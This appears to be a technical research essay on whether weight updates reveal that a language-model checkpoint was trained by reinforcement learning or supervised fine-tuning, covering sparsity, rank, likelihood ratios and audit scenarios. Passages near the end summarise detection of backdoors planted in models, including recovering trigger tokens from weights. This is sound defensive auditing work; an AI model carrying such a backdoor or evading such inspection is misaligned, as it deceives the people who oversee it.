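Numerical rank almost certainly doesn't distinguish RL updates from those of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Full SFT changes nearly every weight, so its updates should be close to full rank, like those of RL. Rounding also brings merged LoRA updates close to full rank, whichever kind of training produced them.

Effective rank might distinguish reinforcement learning from SFT, but there is little evidence that it does. The rank tables in both studies by Mukherjee and colleagues cover only reinforcement-learning and preference runs, so they give no SFT values to compare with the 88% for AdamW. SFT with AdamW may have a similarly high effective rank, since *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* reports a noise-like SFT update. Within reinforcement learning, changing only the optimizer lowers effective rank from about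 88% to 26%, so an inspector who doesn't know the optimizer could not interpret a low value.

If the two methods differ in rank, SFT may produce the lower-rank update, contrary to the popular idea that reinforcement learning is the low-rank method. *Do We Need Adam?* reports that gradients kept a much steadier direction in SFT than in RLVR, and steps in a consistent direction should produce a more concentrated update than steps in unrelated directions. A fair test would be to train the same parent model by SFT and by RLVR with the same optimizer, stop both runs when their updates reach the same size, and compare the rank of the updates in the 32-bit copies of the weights.

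A few singular values far above the rest are good evidence of LoRA, but developers use LoRA for both SFT and reinforcement learning, and Thinking Machines tested it in both. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2026) used it for reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-weight model and obtained reasoning models competitive with fully trained ones. An adapter with only a few hundred trained numbers would point more towards reinforcement learning, because SFT did so much worse at that size in the GSM8K comparison. This clue is most useful when the developer releases the adapter, since a merged checkpoint does not directly show how many numbers were trained.

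## How well the traits separate reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning

To find out how often an auditor would be wrong to infer reinforcement learning from a sparse update, we need checkpoints whose training we know, all measured with the same probe. Wu and colleagues compared thirteen such public checkpoints in bfloat16, using the fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵.

| Checkpoint | Parent | Training | Weights unchanged |
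|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 2.8% |
| Aryabhata-1.0 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT | 3.2% |
| lul-SFT | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 12.1% |
| Satori-SFT-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT | 21.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-GPG | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL | 46.5% |
| MiniMath | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 60.4% |
| DeepCoder | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL | 70.3% |
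| RLinf-math | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL | 70.9% |
| E1-Math | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL | 76.7% |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL | 77.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-MATH-RL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL | 85.7% |

Update sparsity ranges from 2.3% to 60.4% across the six SFT checkpoints and from 46.5% to 85.7% across the seven reinforcement-learning checkpoints. The ranges overlap because MiniMath's update is unusually sparse for an SFT model and the GPG model's update is unusually dense for a reinforcement-learning model. The GPG model is named after its algorithm, a relative of GRPO.

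That pair is the only exception among the 42 possible pairings of an SFT checkpoint with a reinforcement-learning checkpoint. In the other 41, the reinforcement-learning checkpoint is sparser. If sparsity were unrelated to the kind of training, all 1,716 possible orderings of the labels would be equally likely, and only 2 of them separate the groups at least this well. The two groups therefore almost certainly differ in sparsity, but an auditor can't infer from this how often the rule will misclassify new checkpoints.

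### A cut at 30%

Take the rule "if at least 30% of the weights are unchanged, suspect reinforcement learning". All seven reinforcement-learning checkpoints pass, and so does one of the six SFT checkpoints. The likelihood ratio compares the two pass rates:

(7/7) / (1/6) = 6.

A pass is therefore six times as likely from a reinforcement-learning checkpoint as from an SFT one.

How strongly passing the test suggests reinforcement learning depends on how common reinforcement learning is among the checkpoints tested. Suppose 10 of 100 checkpoints come from reinforcement learning and 90 from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and that all 10 reinforcement learning checkpoints pass, along with 15 of the SFT ones. Of the 25 that pass, 10 come from reinforcement learning, so a pass raises the probability from 10% to 40%. An auditor who accused a developer on this basis would be wrong 60% of the time.

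The ratio of 6 is itself very uncertain. With seven passes out of seven, the exact 95% interval for the true pass rate runs from 59% to 100%. With one out of six, it runs from 0.4% to 64%. If we combine the least favourable ends, the likelihood ratio is 0.92, and the test is worthless. If we combine the most favourable ends, it is about 240. (Both rates are unlikely to sit at their extremes together, so a proper interval for the ratio would be somewhat narrower.)

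| Likelihood ratio | Probability after a pass, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 9% | 48% |
| 6 | 40% | 86% |
| 240 | 96% | 99.6% |

The cut is also a choice made after seeing the data, and other choices give other answers.

| Cut | SFT checkpoints that pass | RL checkpoints that pass | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 of 6 | 7 of 7 | 3 |
| 30% | 1 of 6 | 7 of 7 | 6 |
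| 50% | 1 of 6 | 6 of 7 | 5.1 |
| 65% | 0 of 6 | 6 of 7 | infinite |

The infinite ratio in the last row means only that six SFT checkpoints are too few to reveal an error rate of, say, 10%.

### Two families of models

The thirteen checkpoints are not fully independent. Eleven were trained from either DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B or Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the other two are those parent models. All belong to the Qwen family, and nearly all their training was on mathematics. The parent affects the count because a model with many small weights changes more easily in 16 bits.

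An auditor who knows the parent could compare only checkpoints that share it. This removes the overlap in this table, because MiniMath and the GPG model have different parents, but adding one more checkpoint brings it back. JustRL was trained with reinforcement learning from the same parent as MiniMath, and Yu and colleagues, using the same tolerance, found only 34.7% of its weights unchanged. The share for MiniMath, the SFT model, is 26 points higher.

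Another weakness is that two of the checkpoints labeled SFT don't fit the label well. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model that its developers made by further pretraining on mathematical text, which is not SFT in the usual sense. The developers of Aryabhata-1.0 say they merged several models and included a stage of RLVR as well as SFT. Without these two, one of four SFT checkpoints passes the 30% cut and the likelihood ratio falls to 4.

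Finally, developers chose which of these models to publish, and researchers chose which to study. Wu and colleagues note that SFT and RLVR models from the same base are hard to find, which limits controlled comparisons. Nobody has drawn a random sample of the checkpoints an auditor would encounter, and even that sample would probably not include models from a developer with something to hide.

### Testing the cut on other checkpoints

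A fairer test applies the 30% cut to checkpoints that weren't used to choose it. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, measured eight agents, which are models that other developers had trained by reinforcement learning for tasks such as searching the web or calling software tools. Results varied widely even among three agents with the same parent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The coding agent had 96.8% of its weights unchanged, the tool-use agent 53.8% and the long-context memory agent 45.7%. A tool-use agent based on Llama 3.2 3B had 43.2% unchanged. Three of these four agents have denser updates than MiniMath.

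Wu and colleagues knew of this work and describe its agents' updates as relatively dense and similar to those of SFT. They chose to study highly sparse RLVR models instead, so their table probably makes reinforcement learning look more uniform than it is.

Even so, all eight agents meet the cutoff. The next table adds the checkpoints from three more studies, counting each model once. It excludes preference methods such as DPO. The probes differ slightly between studies.

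| Source | SFT checkpoints that pass | RL checkpoints that pass | Lowest RL value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 1 of 6 | 7 of 7 | 46.5% |
| Yuan and colleagues | none measured | 8 of 8 | 43.2% |
| Yu and colleagues | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 34.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 0 of 2 | 10 of 10 | 36.3% |
| Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) | 0 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 68.5% |
| Total | 1 of 13 | 31 of 31 | 34.7% |

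The likelihood ratio rises to 13, which would raise a 10% prior to 59%. The intervals narrow to 89% to 100% for reinforcement learning and 0.2% to 36% for SFT. Their least favourable ends now give a ratio of about 2.5. This is better evidence than the thirteen checkpoints alone, and it suggests the cut carries some information about models trained in the usual way.

The margin is thin, though. Yu and colleagues' two SFT runs left 26.6% and 29.0% of the weights unchanged, so the second was only one point below the cutoff. Shiromani's lowest value for a reinforcement-learning or DPO stage, 26%, would also fall below it. The table omits two runs that Mukherjee and colleagues trained or measured, which used an SFT loss on the model's own filtered answers. Both pass. If they count as SFT, 3 of 15 SFT runs pass and the likelihood ratio drops to 5.

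### On-policy distillation passes too

The auditor must also consider a third possibility besides reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, which is on-policy distillation. All seven distilled models that Yu and colleagues examined pass the 30% cut comfortably. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) also found that ordinary on-policy distillation changes only a small fraction of the student's weights, and that the updates were generally even sparser when the teacher graded fewer tokens.

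Yu and colleagues list DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5 among the models whose developers use on-policy distillation. Suppose that, of 100 checkpoints, 10 come from reinforcement learning, 10 from on-policy distillation and 80 from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). With the error rate from the thirteen checkpoints, about 33 pass, and only 10 of those come from reinforcement learning. The probability that a passing checkpoint comes from reinforcement learning is then 30% rather than 40%. More data on SFT would not fix this, because on-policy distillation produces the same kind of update as reinforcement learning.

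### The learning rate as a common cause

Reinforcement learning usually takes smaller steps than SFT, partly because higher learning rates make it unstable, as Miahi and Belilovsky found. If small steps leave most 16-bit weights unchanged under any method, then sparsity is evidence of small steps, and it points to reinforcement learning only because developers usually use smaller steps with it. Training with fewer steps that add up instead of cancelling would also leave more weights unchanged under either method.

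The likelihood ratio would then depend on how often developers use gentle settings for SFT, and not on the method itself. Suppose one SFT stage in four uses settings as gentle as those of reinforcement learning, and the cut passes every reinforcement learning stage but only that quarter of SFT stages. The likelihood ratio is 4. It would be 2 if half of all SFT stages were that gentle, and 1 if all of them were.

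Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by running SFT and RLVR from the same parent model with identical settings, using answers from another source for the SFT run.

| Explanation of the sparsity | Prediction for the matched runs |
|---|---|
| Step size alone | SFT leaves about as many weights unchanged as RLVR |
| Steadier gradients in SFT | SFT leaves fewer unchanged, and the gap widens at first as training goes on |
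| Familiar text | SFT leaves fewer unchanged, but the gap closes if it uses the model's own answers |
| Avoidance of principal directions in RLVR | Among weights of equal size, RLVR changes fewer of the principal ones and SFT does not |

Both explanations can be true. The matched distillation runs by Piskorz and colleagues support step size, while the steadier SFT gradients that Mukherjee and colleagues found in *Do We Need Adam?* support the second explanation. If SFT gradients are generally steadier, some of the separation would remain in the matched runs. That remaining separation would still not be unique to reinforcement learning, since any noisy training signal would have the same effect.

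Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, offer a single account of SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. For each weight i they define the diagonal Fisher, Fᵢ, as the average of (∂ log π(y|x)/∂θᵢ)² over the model's own responses, where θᵢ is the weight. It measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to that weight. They prove that the expected gradient gᵢ satisfies

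|gᵢ| ≤ s · √Fᵢ,

where s depends on the training method. In reinforcement learning, s is the typical spread of the reward for a prompt, which cannot exceed 0.5 if every reward is 0 or 1. In SFT, s grows as the example answer becomes less likely under the model. For a single example answer with probability p, it is √(1/p − 1). An answer to which the model gives a probability of one in a hundred has an s of about 9.9, so the limit on the gradient is some 20 times higher than in reinforcement learning.

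The formula suggests that SFT produces denser updates than RL even at the same learning rate, but it only bounds the gradient, and only for a single step. The prediction is also clearer for plain SGD than for Adam, the optimizer most developers use, because Adam cancels most of any constant factor in the gradient.

### Whether other features add evidence

An auditor could measure a second feature besides sparsity. If that feature also had a likelihood ratio of 6 and were independent of sparsity within each kind of training, the two ratios would multiply to 36, raising a prior of 10% to 80%. If it followed from sparsity, the probability would stay at the 40% that sparsity alone gives.

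Yu and colleagues measured several features of DeepScaleR, JustRL and the two SFT models trained on their answers. All four models have the same parent. Stable rank, in the last row, is the sum of an update's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is 3 for three equal singular values, and barely above 1 if one is much larger than the others.

| Feature | SFT on DeepScaleR's answers | SFT on JustRL's answers | DeepScaleR (RLVR) | JustRL (RLVR) |
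|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights unchanged | 26.6% | 29.0% | 77.9% | 34.7% |
| Size of update relative to weights | 0.83% | 0.72% | 0.07% | 0.50% |
| Shift of singular values | 0.018% | 0.014% | 0.002% | 0.204% |
| Changes that fall on the top 10% of principal weights | 8.8% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 8.4% |
| Changes that fall on the smallest 10% of weights | 11.8% | 12.2% | 29.7% | 14.4% |
| Stable rank | 46.5 | 27.6 | 16.1 | 12.4 |

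DeepScaleR looks like a typical reinforcement-learning model in every row. JustRL is harder to classify because its weight changes are close to those of the SFT models in sparsity, size and location. All three traits fail to separate JustRL from the SFT models, as we would expect if they all reflect how far training moved the weights.

The spectral shift does worse than fail to help. JustRL's singular values moved more than ten times as far as those of either SFT model, so an auditor who took a small shift as a sign of reinforcement learning would have been misled. Nor is the small shift in DeepScaleR independent evidence. Zhu and colleagues cite the standard result

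‖σ(W₊) − σ(W₀)‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖,

where ‖ΔW‖ is the length of the update. A short update must therefore have a small shift, whatever produced it. If we divide the shift by the size of the update, DeepScaleR scores about 0.03 and the two SFT models about 0.02, which is no real difference.

*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a further reason to doubt how well the traits separate the two kinds of training. It reports that two regular changes in the structure of weight matrices appear after both supervised post-training and reinforcement learning.

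The shape of the mask has a similar problem. DeepScaleR and the SFT models changed very different numbers of weights, but JustRL can be compared with SFT at nearly equal density. In JustRL, 14.4% of the changes fall on the smallest tenth of the weights, compared with 12.2% for SFT on JustRL's answers. About half of that difference comes from the slightly different number of changed weights.

The positions of the changed weights may not separate the two methods either. Zhang and colleagues found that the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher information before training included 47% of the 1% with the largest reinforcement-learning gradients. A run that trained only the 5% with the highest Fisher information kept almost 99% of the gain from full training. Fisher information depends on the parent model and the prompts, not on the reward or the example answers. If it also governs where SFT gradients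 are large, the two methods would favour the same weights. This is a guess, because the experiments covered reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation but not SFT.

Stable rank is the most promising trait. It is lower in both RLVR models than in either SFT model, and it doesn't simply track sparsity, since JustRL has the denser update of the two RLVR models but the lower stable rank. Two more checkpoints fit the pattern. A vision-language model trained by RLVR has a stable rank of 17.3, and the DeepSeek distillation that produced the shared parent has 82.8. The result is surprising because the steadier gradients of SFT should have concentrated its updates in fewer directions.

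There are only three checkpoints of each kind, and the SFT runs used a higher learning rate than is usual in reinforcement learning. Training length may also matter, because Yu and colleagues saw the update spread over more directions as training continued in one SFT run. On-policy distillation again looks like reinforcement learning, with values from 7.1 to 20.3, and SFT with LoRA would produce a low stable rank by design.

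Yu and colleagues also kept only the strongest 1% of directions in each matrix's update, rescaled the result to the original length, and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, where the parent scores 29.2%. The distilled model's accuracy rose from 39.4% to 41.5%, while the SFT model's fell from 38.3% to 1.7%.

The SFT update was originally 17 times as long as the distillation update. Its top directions also held a smaller share of the total, so restoring the length meant stretching them by a factor of roughly 2.6, compared with 1.9 for distillation. An update that large and distorted could break a model whichever method produced it, so the contrast may not come from the training method. The test also compared SFT with on-policy distillation, and RLVR checkpoints could give a different result.

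### The output head

The output head is the last matrix of a language model, which turns its internal state into a score for each possible next token. In 7-billion-weight models, Wu and colleagues found large changes to this matrix under SFT and few under RLVR. They suggest that fitting the example answers in SFT requires these changes. Both kinds of training leave the token embeddings, the corresponding matrix at the input, almost unchanged.

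Comparing the head with other layers of the same model could be useful because a gentle SFT run should change fewer weights everywhere, but the head might still stand out against the layers below it. An auditor would divide the share of changed weights in the head by the share in the middle layers. Wu and colleagues plot the pattern for a few models and don't report error rates for such a ratio.

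Comparing the embeddings with the output head is impossible in many small models, which use a single matrix for both. Developers can also change how they train the output head. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning benefits from shaping the "classifier" quickly, and proposes a method that trains it first. If the classifier is the output head, as seems likely, this method would give a reinforcement-learning checkpoint the feature that Wu and colleagues associate with SFT.

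Yu and colleagues cite earlier work that found SFT for reasoning changes the attention output matrix more than most other matrices. In their own on-policy distillation run, no type of matrix dominated. Like the clue from the output head, this one needs testing on gentle SFT runs before an auditor could rely on it.

### Detectors trained on weights

A natural next step would be to train a classifier on many labelled updates to learn which combination of features works best. There seems to be no published detector of this kind for reinforcement learning, and so no measured error rates, and the closest work is on different questions.

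*Watch the Weights* (2025) looks for new behaviour rather than the training method. It computes the singular directions of the weight difference between two checkpoints and flags a prompt if the model's internal activity aligns unusually strongly with one of them. On five models into which other researchers had trained hidden backdoors with PPO, it detected every backdoor. When it used the final weights instead of the difference, detection remained perfect for only two of the five models, and for one it flagged just 7% of the triggering prompts. So the update from a reinforcement-learning run can reveal what the run taught, at least for a deliberate backdoor. However, the method might well flag the same prompts if SFT had taught the backdoor.

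*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether particular problems were part of a model's reinforcement-learning data. It explains that the usual tests for memorised text work poorly here because reinforcement learning, unlike SFT, does not directly raise the probability of its training text. The paper assumes that the developer used reinforcement learning, which is what the auditor wants to establish.

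Testing a trained detector would require far more SFT checkpoints than anyone has yet compared. Showing with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 5% would take 59 independent SFT checkpoints with no errors, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05, or 93 with one error. The checkpoints would have to come from many different parent models and include SFT at the learning rates used for reinforcement learning, because a detector given only checkpoints trained at the usual settings could score well by recognising the learning rate.

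## What an inspector can infer from a real checkpoint

An inspector rarely receives checkpoints saved just before and just after a single training stage. Often the only earlier checkpoint available is the pretrained base, and someone may have converted, compressed or merged the final model before publishing it.

### With the exact parent

If the inspector has the checkpoint from which the last stage started, ΔW contains only the changes made in that stage. In the first ProRL model, for example, Zhu and colleagues found 38.4% of the parent's weights unchanged. This is above the 30% cutoff, so reinforcement learning is more likely but not established.

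The inspector should first check that the claimed parent is the actual parent. If two unrelated models both had normally distributed weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, only about one in a thousand of their stored bfloat16 values would match by chance. Two models that match on 38% of their values therefore almost certainly share an ancestor. Even a dense SFT stage leaves some trace of ancestry. The distillation that produced the ProRL model's parent left 2.8% of the weights unchanged, nearly 30 times the chance level.

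The difference between two checkpoints can also be sparse when both were trained from the same parent. DeepScaleR and DeepCoder have the same listed parent, and Wu and colleagues found that 66.1% of the parent's weights changed in neither model. The two models therefore match on at least 66.1% of their weights, and an inspector who mistook one for the parent of the other would see a sparse update.

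The direction of the changes can help show whether two runs are related. If they are unrelated, about half the weights that changed in both should have moved in opposite directions. The next table uses Wu and colleagues' figures for two pairs of reinforcement-learning models.

| Pair | Weights changed in both | Changed in opposite directions | Share that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-MATH-RL and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Oat-Zero | 11.53% | 5.60% | 49% |
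| DeepScaleR and DeepCoder | 18.45% | 1.92% | 10% |

The 7-billion-weight pair looks like two independent runs, but DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, which come from the same developers, agree on 90% of the weights that both changed. One may have started from the other, or from a checkpoint saved partway through the other's training. Similar training data could also push some weights the same way, though probably not this many. If the two runs share some training, the parent listed for at least one of them is wrong.

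### With only the pretrained base

Most developers run SFT before reinforcement learning, and many release only the base and final models. The difference between the two is the sum of the weight updates from every stage, so a dense update hides a sparse one. Zhu and colleagues measured the update from each stage separately in two such training sequences.

| Chain | Unchanged by SFT | Unchanged by the later RLVR stage | Unchanged over both stages |
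|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, DeepSeek distillation, ProRL | 2.8% | 38.4% | about 2.8% at most |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, Klear SFT, Klear RLVR | 0.6% | 69.5% | about 0.6% at most |

The last column follows from the other two. A weight that SFT changed will still differ from the base at the end unless reinforcement learning returns it to its exact starting value, which should be rare after a large SFT change. The inspector would therefore find at least 97% of the weights changed in the first chain and 99% in the second, as if the developer had stopped after SFT. A dense SFT stage after reinforcement learning would hide the sparse update equally well.

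Measuring the size of the update doesn't help either. Qi and colleagues measured Klear's SFT update at 29.0% of the size of the weights and its RLVR update at 0.2%. If the two updates are at right angles, their combined size is √(29.0² + 0.2²), or 29.0007%.

A sparse total update is more informative than a dense one. If most of the final weights match the base, no stage in between can have changed most of them, which rules out the usual kind of heavy SFT. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers, for example, applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, and 86% of the weights stayed the same. But many developers run heavy SFT before reinforcement learning, so a dense total update is no evidence that they skipped reinforcement learning.

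An inspector can sometimes find the missing parent, but only if somebody published that intermediate checkpoint. Given the ProRL model and the Qwen base, an inspector could compare the ProRL model with every public model of the same shape. The DeepSeek distillation would stand out because 38% of its weights are identical to the ProRL model's, and the inspector could then use it as the parent.

### With a series of checkpoints

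With a series of checkpoints, the inspector can subtract each one from the next and examine the training stages separately. An interval that contains the end of SFT and the start of reinforcement learning has the same masking problem as the whole chain, so the inspector needs a checkpoint close to the boundary between the two stages.

The checkpoints must also be far enough apart. Almost any training looks sparse over a handful of steps when weights are stored in 16 bits, so finding 95% of them unchanged means little after only ten steps. Wu and colleagues tracked PPO training in models with 1 and 4 billion weights and found that sparsity fell gradually while accuracy fluctuated. A denser update therefore suggests more training, but not necessarily a better model.

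With a series of checkpoints, an inspector can also test whether the weights keep moving in the same direction, which two checkpoints can't show. Suppose there are five equally spaced checkpoints, and the weights move a distance of 1 between each and the next. The first and last checkpoints are 4 apart if every move is in the same direction, and about 2 apart if the directions are unrelated. *Do We Need Adam?* found much steadier gradients in SFT than in RLVR, so the first and last checkpoints should be farther apart in SFT.

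Rounding complicates this test. If a typical weight moves by less than one storage step per interval, the two figures shrink to roughly 2 and 1.4, so even steady training looks partly random. The inspector should use wide intervals, or 32-bit checkpoints if the developer has kept them. Nobody seems to have tested how well this measure separates the two kinds of training in practice.

### Changes of format

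Developers and users routinely convert models from one number format to another, and a conversion can look like training. Some models use float16, which has ten fraction bits where bfloat16 has seven. Converting a float16 model to bfloat16 leaves only about 12.5% of the weights unchanged, because a weight survives exactly only if its three extra bits are all zero. An exact comparison of the two files would therefore look much like the result of SFT, although nobody had trained the model. Converting from bfloat16 to float16 changes almost nothing, since only weights smaller than about 0.000008 lose precision.

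Rounding both files to the coarser format before comparing them fixes this. Skipping this step probably explains the gap of more than 20 points between the two published counts for DeepScaleR.

Quantisation, which compresses weights to eight or four bits so that a model runs on cheaper hardware, is harder to correct for. In a simple 4-bit scheme with 15 evenly spaced values from −0.05 to 0.05, neighbouring values are about 0.007 apart, so rounding moves a typical weight by about 0.002. This is around 10% of the weight's size and a hundred times the size of a typical RLVR update. If the inspector has a full-precision parent and a quantised final model, rounding error obscures the update.

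The inspector can quantise the parent in the same way and compare the 4-bit values, but then both kinds of training look sparse. In this example, an RLVR update of 0.1% of the weights' size would change about 0.2% of the stored values. An SFT update of 0.8%, like those Yu and colleagues measured, would change about 2%.

### Merging and later fine-tuning

Some developers train several specialised models and merge them into one. Yuan and colleagues give the example of UI-TARS2, an agent that operates graphical interfaces. Its developers trained separate agents in separate environments with reinforcement learning and then interpolated their weights.

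The form of the merged update depends on the merging method. Suppose a developer averages three models, and a particular weight differs from the parent's in only one of them, by a single bfloat16 step. The average differs from the parent's value by a third of a step, so rounding returns it to that value. Plain averaging can therefore erase many small changes and leave a sparse update.

Yuan and colleagues proposed RAM, a merging method that averages a change only if at least two models share it. RAM keeps changes found in only one model at full size, and a variant called RAM+ enlarges them by up to 20%. They merged three reinforcement-learning agents, for coding, tool use and long-context memory. With RAM+, the merged model averaged 66.6% on twelve tests, compared with 57.8% for the best single agent, so developers have good reason to merge. By the researchers' count, the three agents together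 changed about 74% of the parent's weights. A merge that preserves all those changes would leave about 26% unchanged and fall below the 30% cutoff, even though every change came from reinforcement learning.

Later fine-tuning by a customer or another developer adds another update. A heavy later stage would hide the earlier one, while a light one could leave the combined update looking sparse. For example, if reinforcement learning leaves 77% of the weights unchanged and later SFT leaves 60% unchanged, then between roughly 37% and 60% are unchanged overall. The checkpoint would pass the sparsity check, and the inspector could not tell that there were two stages.

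The developer controls several of these settings and could use them to mislead an inspector, so the traits are more reliable when the developer has no reason to hide anything.

### Whether the update reveals the kind of reinforcement learning

Even an inspector who is confident that a model had reinforcement learning may want to know what the developer trained it to do. Zhu and colleagues examined six agents and two preference-trained models:

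- Three agents trained from Qwen3-8B, for web research, deep search and software engineering.
- Three agents trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for planning, simulated shopping and a text-based household game.
- Two models trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference data, one with DPO and one with SimPO.

The reported pattern was the same in all of the models: the singular values barely changed, the principal directions rotated only slightly, and the updates tended to avoid principal weights. An inspector could not use this pattern to tell a shopping agent from a preference-trained chat model. This is unsurprising if the pattern mainly reflects small updates and rounding, since neither depends on the task. However, the published plots show single layers for several measurements, so the models could differ in ways the plots do not show.

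The share of changed weights varies between agents. Of the three that Yuan and colleagues merged, only the coding agent had a very sparse update. The tool-use agents based on Qwen and Llama both had dense updates, but both came from the ToolRL project, so they may have shared training settings as well as a task.

The coding agent's update was sparser than any in Wu and colleagues' comparison, so it does not fit the similarity to SFT that they see in these agents.

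The dense agents may also be less unusual than they look. The Qwen tool-use agent changed 46.2% of the weights and the memory agent 54.3%. If they had changed unrelated positions, about 25% of the weights would have changed in both. The published shares imply 26% to 27%. Small weights change most easily in 16 bits, so the overlap should have been well above 25%.

One possible explanation is that the comparison used 32-bit files. In such a file, a weight of any size counts as changed once it has moved by more than 0.00001. If the movements follow a bell curve, a typical movement of 0.000014 to 0.000016 would produce the reported shares. Movements of that size, about 0.07% to 0.08% of a typical weight of 0.02, are normal for reinforcement learning. After rounding to bfloat16, more than 80% of the weights would be unchanged, so the updates that appeared dense would look like ordinary sparse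 ones. Anyone with the files could check this by rounding the weights to bfloat16 and counting the changes again.

The values of the changes contain information about the task. Yuan and colleagues took the changes that only one agent had made and added them to the parent. This improved performance on that agent's tasks and hardly affected the others. But they had to run the resulting models to learn this, and they needed the other agents to identify which changes were unique.

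### What other weight comparisons recover

Other methods also start from the difference between two checkpoints, but look for what the model learned instead of how the developer trained it.

Besides detecting backdoors, the method in *Watch the Weights* can show what developers concentrated on in fine-tuning. The paper reports signs of training on mathematical problem solving, emoji use and prompt-writing for the image generator Midjourney in public OLMo, Llama and Qwen models, and checks these findings against OLMo's published training data. The method does not need the training data, but it can detect only behaviours that some prompt brings out.

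*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the mixture of training data, such as 60% sports articles and 40% business articles. It builds 15 artificial checkpoints by interpolating between the base model and the final model. At each checkpoint, it calculates how far a training step on labelled examples from each category would move the weights towards the final model. Categories whose examples would move the weights further in that direction probably made up more of the training data.

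The best version of the method, which also requires training many extra models on known mixtures, had an average error of 4.6 percentage points per category for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2. Guessing equal shares gave an error of 15.4 points. BERT and GPT-2 are small, old models, and the researchers fine-tuned them on fixed, labelled text. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own training text, so someone would have to adapt and test the method before using it on an RLVR checkpoint.

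Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for a backdoor's trigger phrase without running the suspect model. The method scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight changes in the early layers act on it. The raw scores are almost useless, because even two harmless fine-tunes of the same base produce similar token rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with the average and spread of that token's scores across several harmless fine-tunes, and picks the token that stands out most.

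| Method | What it aims to recover | What the inspector needs besides the base and final weights |
|---|---|---|
| *Watch the Weights* | Behaviours learned in fine-tuning | Ordinary prompts, and the means to run the model |
| Huang and colleagues | Shares of each kind of training data | Labelled samples from the same source as the training data |
| Khilar | A token from a backdoor's trigger phrase | About five harmless fine-tunes of the same base |

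None of these methods identifies the training algorithm, but an inspector could also use Khilar's comparison with reference models to try to tell SFT from reinforcement learning. The inspector could train a few models from the exact parent with SFT and a few with reinforcement learning, at various learning rates and training lengths, and see which ones the unknown update resembles. This would remove the differences between parents that make published percentages hard to compare. It would still fail if SFT and reinforcement learning gave the same result at plausible settings.

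### Screening, checking a recipe and proof

Counting unchanged weights takes little enough compute to use as a screen. A laboratory or regulator with hundreds of checkpoints and their parents could run the count on all of them and look further into those with surprising results. A surprising count is a reason to request training records, but it is too weak to support an accusation by itself.

The traits are more useful for checking a recipe that the developer has declared, because a declaration can be inconsistent with the weights. Suppose the developer claims that the last stage was 400 steps of GRPO, using Adam with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Singh's limit for PyTorch's default settings is 7.3 learning rates per step, so no weight can have moved by more than

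400 × 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 0.003,

apart from rounding and a negligible amount of weight decay. If the weights have a typical size of 0.02, an SFT update as large as Klear's would move them by about 0.006 on average, and more than half would exceed the limit. The declared parent, settings or list of stages would then have to be wrong.

This check catches only large discrepancies. An undeclared SFT stage with an update of 0.8% would move a typical weight by 0.00016, far below the limit. An inspector who has the developer's data and code can do better by repeating the run. Shiromani's re-runs of a DPO stage almost exactly matched the released model's share of unchanged weights, so a gap of several percentage points would be good reason to doubt the recipe. A matching share would still not prove that the developer followed the recipe, because another one could give the same result.

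The strongest conclusions an inspector can draw from the weights alone are that two models share an ancestor and that a declared training recipe could not have produced the weights. Proving that a developer used reinforcement learning would require evidence from the training run, such as the sampled responses, their rewards and intermediate checkpoints.
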